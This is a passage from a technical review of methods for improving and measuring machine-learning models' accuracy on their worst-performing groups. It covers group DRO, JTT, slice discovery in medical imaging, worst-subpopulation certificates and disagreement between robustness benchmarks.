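| Class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

JTT's advantage over standard training shrank to 0.6 points on average, and class reweighting beat JTT by 2.1 points. On Waterbirds, JTT was 0.1 points ahead of standard training, which scored 85.5% here, compared with 60.0% in the 2019 experiments. Much of JTT's apparent gain on that benchmark therefore disappears when standard training gets the same search.

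Among the methods that use group labels in training, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 8.4 points. Only 7% of the pairs in MultiNLI contain a negation word, so the spurious correlation affects a small part of the data. Group subsampling removes the correlation by discarding about 96% of the training pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the loss of data outweighs the benefit. On Waterbirds, group subsampling had the highest score of any method with 224 training images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

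Group subsampling was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the training data, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12.

Choosing models by average validation accuracy reduced mean worst-group accuracy much more, by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO, 15.6 for standard training, 19.7 for JTT and 24.4 for class subsampling. Subtracting these losses from the scores above shows how much group labels help at each stage. The table gives the best method in each situation.

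| | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels in training | 63.1% (class reweighting) | 76.2% (class reweighting) |
| Group labels in training | 68.4% (group subsampling) | 80.5% (group DRO) |

Group labels raise worst-group accuracy by 12 or 13 points when they are in the validation set, compared with four or five when they are in the training set. Standard training with group-labelled validation data reached 73.5%, while group DRO chosen by average accuracy reached 65.6%, although it had a group label for every training example. A developer who can label only a few examples should therefore start with the validation set.

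Methods that trained without group labels also needed more careful tuning. On CivilComments, the fifth-best settings for class reweighting scored 15.7 points below the best. For the methods that trained with group labels, this difference was at most 2.7 points on all four datasets.

### Choosing by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues found that a criterion without group labels can avoid most of this loss. They stopped training at the point with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set, then compared the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set with the best that any stopping point would have given. For each dataset, the next table shows the average loss in percentage points across many training methods, and whether they count class imbalance among the dataset's shifts.

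| | Class imbalance | Chosen by worst-class accuracy | Chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | no | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | no | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

The experiment was about choosing when to stop training, but the result was similar when the other settings were also chosen this way. The average drop compared with selection by worst-group accuracy was less than two points.

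Choosing models by worst-class accuracy helps mostly on datasets with a rare class. When one class is rare, selecting by overall accuracy favours models that seldom predict it, and these models do badly on the groups within that class. Worst-class accuracy rules them out, even though it tracks worst-group accuracy only loosely. If blond men make up 5.7% of blond people, as in CelebA's training set, a 40-point gain in accuracy on them would raise accuracy on the blond class by only 2.3 points. The criterion works on CelebA mainly because a model that labels more people blond tends to identify more blond men too.

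Selecting models by worst-class accuracy should therefore fail when the classes are equally common and the minority groups are small. Suppose a spurious attribute matches the class in 98% of the examples of each class. A classifier that uses only the attribute scores 98% on both classes and 0% on both minority groups. A second classifier that scores 95% on every group also scores 95% on both classes. Selecting by either worst-class or overall accuracy would choose the first classifier.

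The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a task of detecting breast cancer in tissue pictures from two hospitals. Half the pictures show cancer, and the hospital matches the class in 98% of all pictures. On the 200 validation pictures, a standard model's only errors were the two pictures in one group, so its worst-class accuracy was 98%, but on the test set it classified only 9.2% of its worst group correctly.

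This problem would not show up on Waterbirds, because its validation set has balanced habitats. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% on each class, so even worst-class accuracy would reveal its reliance on the background.

Yang and colleagues also compared training methods when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. JTT's worst-group accuracy averaged 60.1% over 12 datasets, almost the same as the 59.9% for standard training. Resampling the classes reached 64.3%, and retraining the last layer with balanced classes reached 66.1%. On CelebA, JTT scored 48.3%, standard training 57.6% and class resampling 74.1%.

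### Why an assumption has to replace the labels

Every method that works without group labels must assume something about the spurious feature, because inputs and class labels alone do not determine which feature a model should use. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the training set contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. If the task were instead to recognise backgrounds, with 0 for water and 1 for land, every picture and label would stay the same, but the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

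A training method that gets only these data must produce the same classifier for both tasks. For a waterbird on land, the correct answer is 0 in the bird task and 1 in the background task. The classifier's accuracies on mismatched pictures therefore add up to 100% across the two tasks, so its accuracy is at most 50% in at least one of them. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help.

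In the real Waterbirds training set, the labels of 240 mismatched pictures follow the bird rather than the background. This suggests that the bird is the core feature only if we assume that the core feature predicts the class best. Colored MNIST violates that assumption, because its wrong labels can make the digit a weaker predictor than the colour. If two features each match the class in 90% of examples, independently of each other within each class, swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the data can't be used to tell which one might stop predicting the class once the model is in use.

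The methods above rely on different assumptions:

| | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, *Discovering Latent Groups* | The model learns the spurious feature first, so its errors reveal the minority. | The core feature is as easy to learn, or the errors are mostly wrong labels. |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | The spurious feature is strong enough to pull minority examples towards the wrong class. | The correlation or the feature is weak. |
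| GEORGE, *SAGE* | Clusters of features correspond to the relevant groups. | Clusters reflect harmless variation, such as pose or lighting. |
| Selection by worst-class accuracy | Models that do well on the rarest or hardest class also do well on the worst group. | Classes are balanced and minority groups are small. |

The superclass method adds information from outside the data. A person specifies that the task concerns birds, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, is used to identify which parts of a picture belong to a bird. This separates the bird from its background. When two features both belong to the bird, the method cannot separate them and instead spreads its reliance over many features.

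Li and colleagues point out that methods which treat simple features such as colour as spurious fail when the task is to recognise colours. They tested their method on a swapped version of CelebA, with gender as the class and hair colour as the attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. This is a mild test, since standard training already did well on the worst group.

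Labelled validation data can resolve the ambiguity. If the set includes waterbirds on land, a model that relies on the background will score badly on them, and the developer can reject it. This helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues found that labels helped more in validation than in training.

### Partial, inexact and noisy labels

Developers often have group labels for only some examples. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, propose a cautious way to use them, called worst-off DRO. It assigns the unlabelled examples to groups in the way that maximises the group DRO objective, while keeping each group's share close to its share among the labelled examples. Training then reduces the resulting loss, which is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss if the true assignment is among those allowed.

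The limits on the group shares come from the labelled examples. If K of them are a random sample, the measured share of a given group differs from its true share by more than δ with probability at most

2 exp(−2Kδ²).

For 1,000 labels and a margin of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. That margin is too wide to be much use for a group that makes up 1% of the data, because the method could assign anywhere from 0% to 6% of the examples to that group.

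Lokhande and colleagues also assume that labels are missing at random when they estimate the shares this way. This is doubtful in one of their own examples, where people choose not to reveal their race or gender. Those people may differ from the ones who answer, and a minority with more to lose may be less willing to answer. Allowing a wider margin makes the method less dependent on the estimate but makes the objective more pessimistic.

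Inexact groups can still be useful if they separate most of the relevant examples. Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with lipstick and four unrelated labels, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these groups and 86.7% with the exact ones. The inexact groups therefore gave 84% of the gain that the exact groups did, presumably because lipstick is a good indicator of the gender label.

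The reproducibility study tested inferring group labels from very little data. Most of its minority groups had only eight training images and two validation images. To infer groups, it used SpRAy, which maps the parts of each image that influenced the model's decision and then clusters the maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers inspected plots of the clusters and marked the groups by hand.

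Even then, they obtained usable labels for only five of nine datasets. For the hair-colour task in CelebA, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender. For a task with smiling faces and watermarks, SpRAy put 30 pictures in one minority group, but only 20% of them belonged there. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the five datasets with the true labels and with the inferred ones. Both classes have a minority group in the symmetric versions, but only one does in the asymmetric versions.

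| | Before correction | Group DRO, true → inferred | DFR, true → inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares on bright or dark backgrounds, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3 → 49.0 | 4.8 → 5.0 |
| The same, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8 → 56.0 | 50.0 → 45.2 |
| Smiling faces with watermarks, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8 → 40.8 | 34.1 → 18.8 |
| Tissue from two hospitals, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6 → 38.6 | 60.5 → 57.5 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7 → 59.3 | 70.8 → 66.7 |

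Inferred labels usually lowered the scores. On the tissue pictures, group DRO with inferred labels did worse than the uncorrected model. But on the smiling faces, group DRO scored 36 points higher with inferred labels than with true ones, which is hard to explain except by luck in choosing the model.

The validation sets had so few minority-group pictures that chance could easily affect which model was chosen. The study chose models by the average of the four group accuracies. When a minority group has two pictures, each one changes that average by 12.5 points, while each picture in a group of 98 changes it by about 0.3. In the symmetric datasets, the choice of model therefore depended largely on four of the 200 validation pictures. Suppose one model is right on 60% of a minority group and another on 40%. If their results on two validation pictures are independent, the worse model scores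 higher 18% of the time, and the two tie 35% of the time.

The study also put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, it refitted the last layer on training pictures. The network already classified most of these correctly, so there was little left to fix. DFR did considerably better on the follicle pictures, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures and the network had not fitted them all.

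The study's most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits each picture until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4% on the asymmetric version of the smiling faces, but lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2% on the asymmetric tissue pictures. The method replaces group labels with the teacher's prior knowledge of which features matter. In the study, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, as a stand-in for a human expert.

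## Finding weak groups that nobody has labelled

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has named. Even the methods that infer groups for training were tested on named groups, such as blond men. With new data, nobody may know which groups to name. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe this problem as hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class contains distinct kinds of case that the labels do not separate, and a model may do badly on one of them. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and partly solid tumours.

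### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. CXR14 is a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on it and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

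| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a correct answer matters most for patients who have not yet been treated with a drain. The network did worst on these patients, but the overall figure didn't show this because most of the test cases had drains.

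Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this kind of search "error auditing". It depends on the auditor recognising a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one. They also tried schema completion, in which experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and use it to label the test set. On pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, AUROC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Part of the problem was that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Schema completion misses any subclass the experts did not think of, and new treatments can make the list obsolete.

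Their last approach, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to search for the groups. They clustered the network's features for each class and compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error. On CXR14, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, which roughly matched the radiologist's finding. On MURA the clusters were nearly useless, with hardware in 29% of cases in one and 26% in the other. Across all these experiments, performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%.

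### How slice discovery works

Later researchers developed the clustering approach into slice discovery, where a slice is a group of examples with a shared characteristic. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out a three-step procedure that many later methods adapt:

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples that it did not train on. Convert each example into a vector with a second network, such as CLIP, which places pictures and captions in the same space.
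2. Cluster the vectors together with the true and predicted classes.
3. Describe each cluster by finding the phrase whose vector lies closest to the cluster's average.

A person can then inspect the clusters with many errors and describe what their members have in common. That description is a guess until someone measures the classifier's accuracy on new examples that fit it.

The clustering step assumes that every example comes from one of K slices. It chooses the slices that maximise the sum, over all examples, of the logarithm of

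Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(vector | slice j) × [P(true class | slice j) × P(predicted class | slice j)]^γ.

When γ is 0, the method groups examples by appearance alone. A larger γ puts more weight on the true and predicted classes, which separates mistakes from correct answers but makes the members of a slice look less alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test tasks, each with at least one known weak group, from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Their method, Domino, found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

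In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested Domino and four other methods on familiar benchmarks. They matched each known weak group to the discovered slice that fitted it best. The table gives the share of the slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the group, then the share of the whole slice that did. On CelebA the task was to predict sex, and the weak groups were blond men and women with heavy make-up.

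| Top ten / whole slice | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% / 5% | 61% / 49% | 75% / 58% |
| GEORGE | 34% / 15% | 55% / 20% | 64% / 26% |
| HiBug2 | 25% / 25% | 60% / 58% | 40% / 34% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 5% | 25% / 10% | 7% / 11% |
| k-means | 5% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 12% / 13% |

Someone might well identify the problem from Domino's top ten pictures on Waterbirds alone, but the full slice would be a very poor estimate of the group. CB-SLICE scored between 78% and 92% on the top ten across these benchmarks. However, it needs a network trained to recognise labelled concepts, which on Waterbirds included the background, so it found groups whose defining attribute someone had already labelled.

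### Medical results from 2025 and 2026

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Accuracy was around 90% on most of the slices but below 60% on some. Splitting the patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak.

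In a collection of skin lesions, they found a slice of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. This is less surprising than it looks, because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions and malignant lesions are rare. Almost any set of lesions that the classifier flags as malignant will therefore have low accuracy. If it had flagged all 738, its accuracy would have been 2.3%. The slice may be little more than a set of false alarms, although the slices in this data set did match visible features such as a lesion's colour and size.

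Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, give a more useful example. They used 4,010 ultrasound videos to study two models that estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Both models had unusually large errors on recordings made with a contrast agent and on poor-quality views. A clinic can recognise both conditions and have a person measure those recordings. The pattern is also less likely to be due to chance, because two separately trained models failed on the same kinds of video.

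The weak group is not always demographic. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that a mammogram classifier missed more abnormalities when the image showed architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed cases.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers and searched for them using different kinds of information. The table gives what share of the best slice's top ten members had the planted attribute. For comparison, the last row gives the share among all misclassified images, without clustering.

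| | Spurious link with medical devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Metadata only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All mistakes, no clustering | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Metadata worked best on the side views because it included the view. When the weakness came from wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than looking at all the mistakes together, and more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no valid slice.

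### When slices mislead

A slice can point to a weakness the model doesn't have. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they stand beside trees. Among 100 pictures of giraffes beside trees, it misses about 30. A method that searches for similar-looking mistakes could gather 20 of these mistakes into one slice, which would wrongly suggest that trees cause them.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens. They showed slices (groups of photographs) to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought the model failed. The researchers then collected other pictures that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct,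 compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random sets of mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was statistically significant.

Even descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of discovered slices. Three students saw each slice, and they all gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices. Users of slice discovery therefore need to test each description on new examples.

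Automatic descriptions do not remove the difficulty. Konforti and colleagues show a group of women's faces for which Domino generated the description "man". Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, looked for weaknesses in classifiers of dog breeds and military vehicles. Because the main object tends to dominate a picture's vector, they subtracted each class's average vector to bring out the surroundings. This helped them find artificial disturbances in the dog pictures, but the descriptions of the military vehicle clusters overlapped. They conclude that the method is not ready for full automation.

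The vectors may also lack the relevant information. Networks learn to ignore variation that does not help with their task, such as differences between X-ray machines. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that this can hide the causes of failure. They instead grouped images by the balance of coarse and fine detail. One of these groups had an AUROC of 0.645 for detecting fluid around the lungs, while groups based on age, sex and view all scored between 0.82 and 0.87.

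That group is probably not a coherent slice, because its score equals the score reported for the outliers, a mixture of all the images from clusters with fewer than ten members. On a Spanish data set, the outliers scored above the overall average for two of the three conditions. Unusual image detail may be a useful warning sign, but this result does not identify a specific type of X-ray on which the classifier fails.

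### The worst subpopulation of a given size

One can also measure the worst case without naming any groups. Li and colleagues, who studied the warfarin model, choose a set of covariates Z, such as age and scanner type, and a minimum share α. They then ask how high the average loss could be in any subpopulation that Z can define and that makes up at least α of the population. Let μ(z) be the average loss among people whose covariates equal z. The worst-case loss is

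W_α = the maximum of E_Q[μ(Z)] over all subpopulations Q with a share of at least α.

There are infinitely many such subpopulations, but the worst one simply contains the people with the highest values of μ. W_α is therefore the average of μ over the worst fraction α of the population, which also equals

the minimum over η of η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α.

Suppose a clinic's classifier has these error rates:

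| | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, main scanner | 70% | 4% |
| Children, main scanner | 20% | 8% |
| Adults, portable scanner | 8% | 20% |
| Children, portable scanner | 2% | 50% |

The average error is 7%. The worst tenth of patients is everyone scanned on the portable machine, so W at α = 10% is (2 × 50% + 8 × 20%) / 10 = 26%. The second formula gives the same result with η = 20%, since 20% + (0.02 × 30%) / 0.1 = 26%. At α = 5%, W rises to 32%.

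If α is hard to choose, one can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which W_α stays within it. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. If the clinic accepts an error rate of up to 20%, its certificate is 15%, because the worst 15% of patients have an average error of (2 × 50% + 8 × 20% + 5 × 8%) / 15 = 20%. Every larger subpopulation defined by age and scanner also meets the limit. A smaller certificate is better because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations.

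μ is unknown because each patient supplies only one loss. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from Z, use it to rank held-out examples, and correct for its errors. The corrected estimate approximates the actual average loss on the held-out examples that the second model ranks worst. If the second model ranks the examples inaccurately, it selects a group that is not the worst, and the classifier looks safer than it is.

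### When the worst case merely collects the errors

Whether W_α is informative depends on the choice of covariates Z. If Z includes the whole image and its label, every example can form its own group, and the worst subpopulation is the set of misclassified examples. Any classifier with a 7% error rate would then have a worst-case error of 70% at α = 10%, and a certificate of 35% for a limit of 20%. These figures follow from the average error alone, so they don't show where the classifier fails.

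The reply is to limit Z to attributes that could plausibly define a shift, such as age, hospital or scanner, but the result then covers only those attributes. A certificate based on age and sex would not have revealed the missing chest drains unless drains were much more common at some ages or in one sex.

A related approach chooses a large family of overlapping groups in advance and seeks a guarantee for all of them. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires a model's predicted probabilities to be approximately right within every group in the family. For example, in each group, about 20% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk of a disease should have it.

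To achieve this, an algorithm looks for patients in the same group, with the same predicted value, whose predictions are wrong on average. It shifts those predictions by the average error and repeats the search. If a correction affects a share s of all patients and the average error is d, it reduces the mean squared error by s × d². The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm can make at most 10,000 corrections if each one affects at least 1% of patients and fixes an average error of at least 10 percentage points.

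Multicalibration does not guarantee high accuracy in each group. A model that gave everyone in a group that group's average risk would be calibrated for the group but would not separate its ill members from its healthy ones.

### False finds among many candidates

A search through hundreds of possible groups will find some that look weak only by chance, just as the lowest of several measured accuracies tends to be too low. The usual remedy is to search one part of the data and test the findings on another. *SubROC* (2025) does this for groups defined by combinations of attributes. It compares each group's score with the scores of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and corrects for the number of groups it tests.

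Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, applied a similar check to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They listed yes-or-no properties of the test questions and compared the error rates of questions with and without each property. To see what gaps chance could produce, they shuffled the yes and no labels and repeated the comparison. Properties that passed this comparison also had to show a gap of at least ten points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

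The model answered 160 questions about linked tables. It was wrong on 65.0% of those that required three lookups to find a project's code and 7.5% of those that required one lookup. The check confirmed this pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen.

The model may still have had weak groups despite that result. In simulations with the same sample sizes, the check confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the check to detect it in about 80% of simulations. In one set-up with no real patterns, 23.0% of searches selected at least one false pattern, and 8.5% still had one after the held-out test.

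Larger test sets are the main way to reduce both kinds of error. Even a test of a single property chosen in advance needs about 390 examples with the property and 390 without it to detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 50% four times out of five. A search over many properties needs more examples.

### When group labels are sensitive

Some of the most important groups are hard to label for legal or personal reasons. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) points out that testing on subsets, an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, is possible only with data on who belongs to each subset. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit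 consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows such processing to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. In the United States, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, except where another rule requires it, as for home loans. People may also refuse to answer because they fear someone will leak the data or use it against them.

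An audit needs far fewer labels than training does. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 people per group, and an auditor can recruit volunteers who agree to have their labels used only for the audit. But these volunteers may differ from the people who refuse.

Slice discovery needs no sensitive labels, but it cannot replace a demographic audit. The slices Bissoto and colleagues found did not match patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so a moderate gap between ethnic groups could be spread over many slices without making any of them stand out.

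Another option is to infer the missing attributes. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict attributes such as age band, sex and image quality from medical images. They use a small labelled set to make the predicted probabilities more reliable, then look for weak groups in images without these labels. Inferring image quality is unobjectionable, but a hospital that infers a patient's sex or ethnicity creates the sensitive record it had avoided collecting.

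Inferred labels can also make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, a classifier is right for 90% of one and 70% of the other, and the inferred label is wrong for a fifth of each. If the classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors within each group, the measured accuracies will be 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

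## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

A method's success on Waterbirds is useful to a developer with other data only if different benchmarks rank methods in a similar order. Papers that introduce a method are poor evidence of whether they do. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that each such paper compares its method with a few others on its own choice of datasets, networks and settings. Yang and colleagues ran the largest comparison under shared conditions, and Bell and colleagues used its results to argue that the benchmarks often conflict.

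### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, has six image datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, ImageNetBG, NICO++ and Living-17), two text datasets (CivilComments and MultiNLI) and four medical ones. Three of the medical datasets appeared above. The fourth, CXRMultisite, combines chest X-rays from two medical centres so that 90% of pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of healthy patients from the other.

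The 20 training methods include standard training, group DRO, JTT, last-layer retraining (DFR) and several losses designed for rare classes. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on the validation data and reran it with three random seeds. They made this comparison with group labels available in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither, training more than 10,000 models in total.

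The main results are for the case with no group labels, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. The gains are spread unevenly across the datasets. The last row leaves out MIMICNotes because its published score for standard training is unreliable, as explained earlier.

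| No group labels | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Mean of seven others | 60.0% | 59.2% | 59.3% |

Outside the first four datasets, neither method improved on standard training on average. CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of group DRO's total gain.

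Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their dominant kind of shift. They found consistent gains on spurious correlations and class imbalance, little improvement on attribute imbalance and none on unseen groups. To find which part of a network was responsible, they trained the feature layers and the final layer separately, either on the original data or with groups (or classes) rebalanced. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training.

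| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rebalancing the final layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

This fits the earlier results on last-layer retraining, which helps when a network has the right features but uses them badly.

However, the gains on spurious correlation are hard to separate from those on class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list four datasets with a spurious correlation, and three of them (Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite) also have unequal classes. On the fourth, MetaShift, which has no class imbalance, DFR without group labels scored 0.7 points below standard training, and the best other method scored 3.0 points above standard training. Much of the apparent progress on spurious correlations without group labels may therefore come from balancing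 the classes.

Later papers have reused these scores, so any weakness in the original experiments carries over to them. For example, Park and colleagues report the same figures for standard training and group DRO in their comparison as SubpopBench does.

### The conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++

Bell and colleagues used SubpopBench scores for methods with full access to group labels to compute Pearson's correlation across methods for each pair of benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar conflicts in WILDS, another collection of distribution-shift benchmarks.

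If every method had already solved Waterbirds, its ranking would be arbitrary. Bell and colleagues reject this explanation because the methods differed about equally on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. They instead ask whether each benchmark is a valid test of resistance to spurious correlations, and set three requirements:

- Standard training must fail. Its accuracy should differ clearly between groups, which they measure by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
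- The benchmark must tell methods apart. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- Similar benchmarks must agree. Two benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank methods similarly, and agreement should fall as they become less alike.

A test of the last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Counting how often the attribute and the class occur together is not enough, because a network may be unable to use the attribute. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the background labels would still correlate with the bird classes, but the correlation would not harm the network's performance.

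Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They define the difficulty due to spurious correlation as

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, standard model) ],

where X and Y are the inputs and correct classes of the worst test group. A large K means that a model discouraged from using the attribute explains that group much better. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds. If K is an average over examples in natural logarithms, as its size suggests, this is the value one would get if the reweighted model gave the correct class a probability of 75% where the standard model gave it 20%.

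As intended, K rose when the correlation in the data was strengthened or noise was added to the birds, and fell when noise was added to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted model with group DRO gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets. Randomly changing the attribute labels made K less able to detect the correlation in the data, so K depends on good group labels.

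The paper also introduces two benchmarks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the region is too hard to recognise in them to be a useful clue. The last column of the table shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in K.

| | K | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
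|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
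| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

NICO++ has the lowest K, −0.47, so spurious correlation is not the main reason it is difficult. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the agreement requirement. They consider the other benchmarks valid but argue that nobody should use CelebA, because its labels reinforce harmful views of gender.

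### How firm the verdicts are

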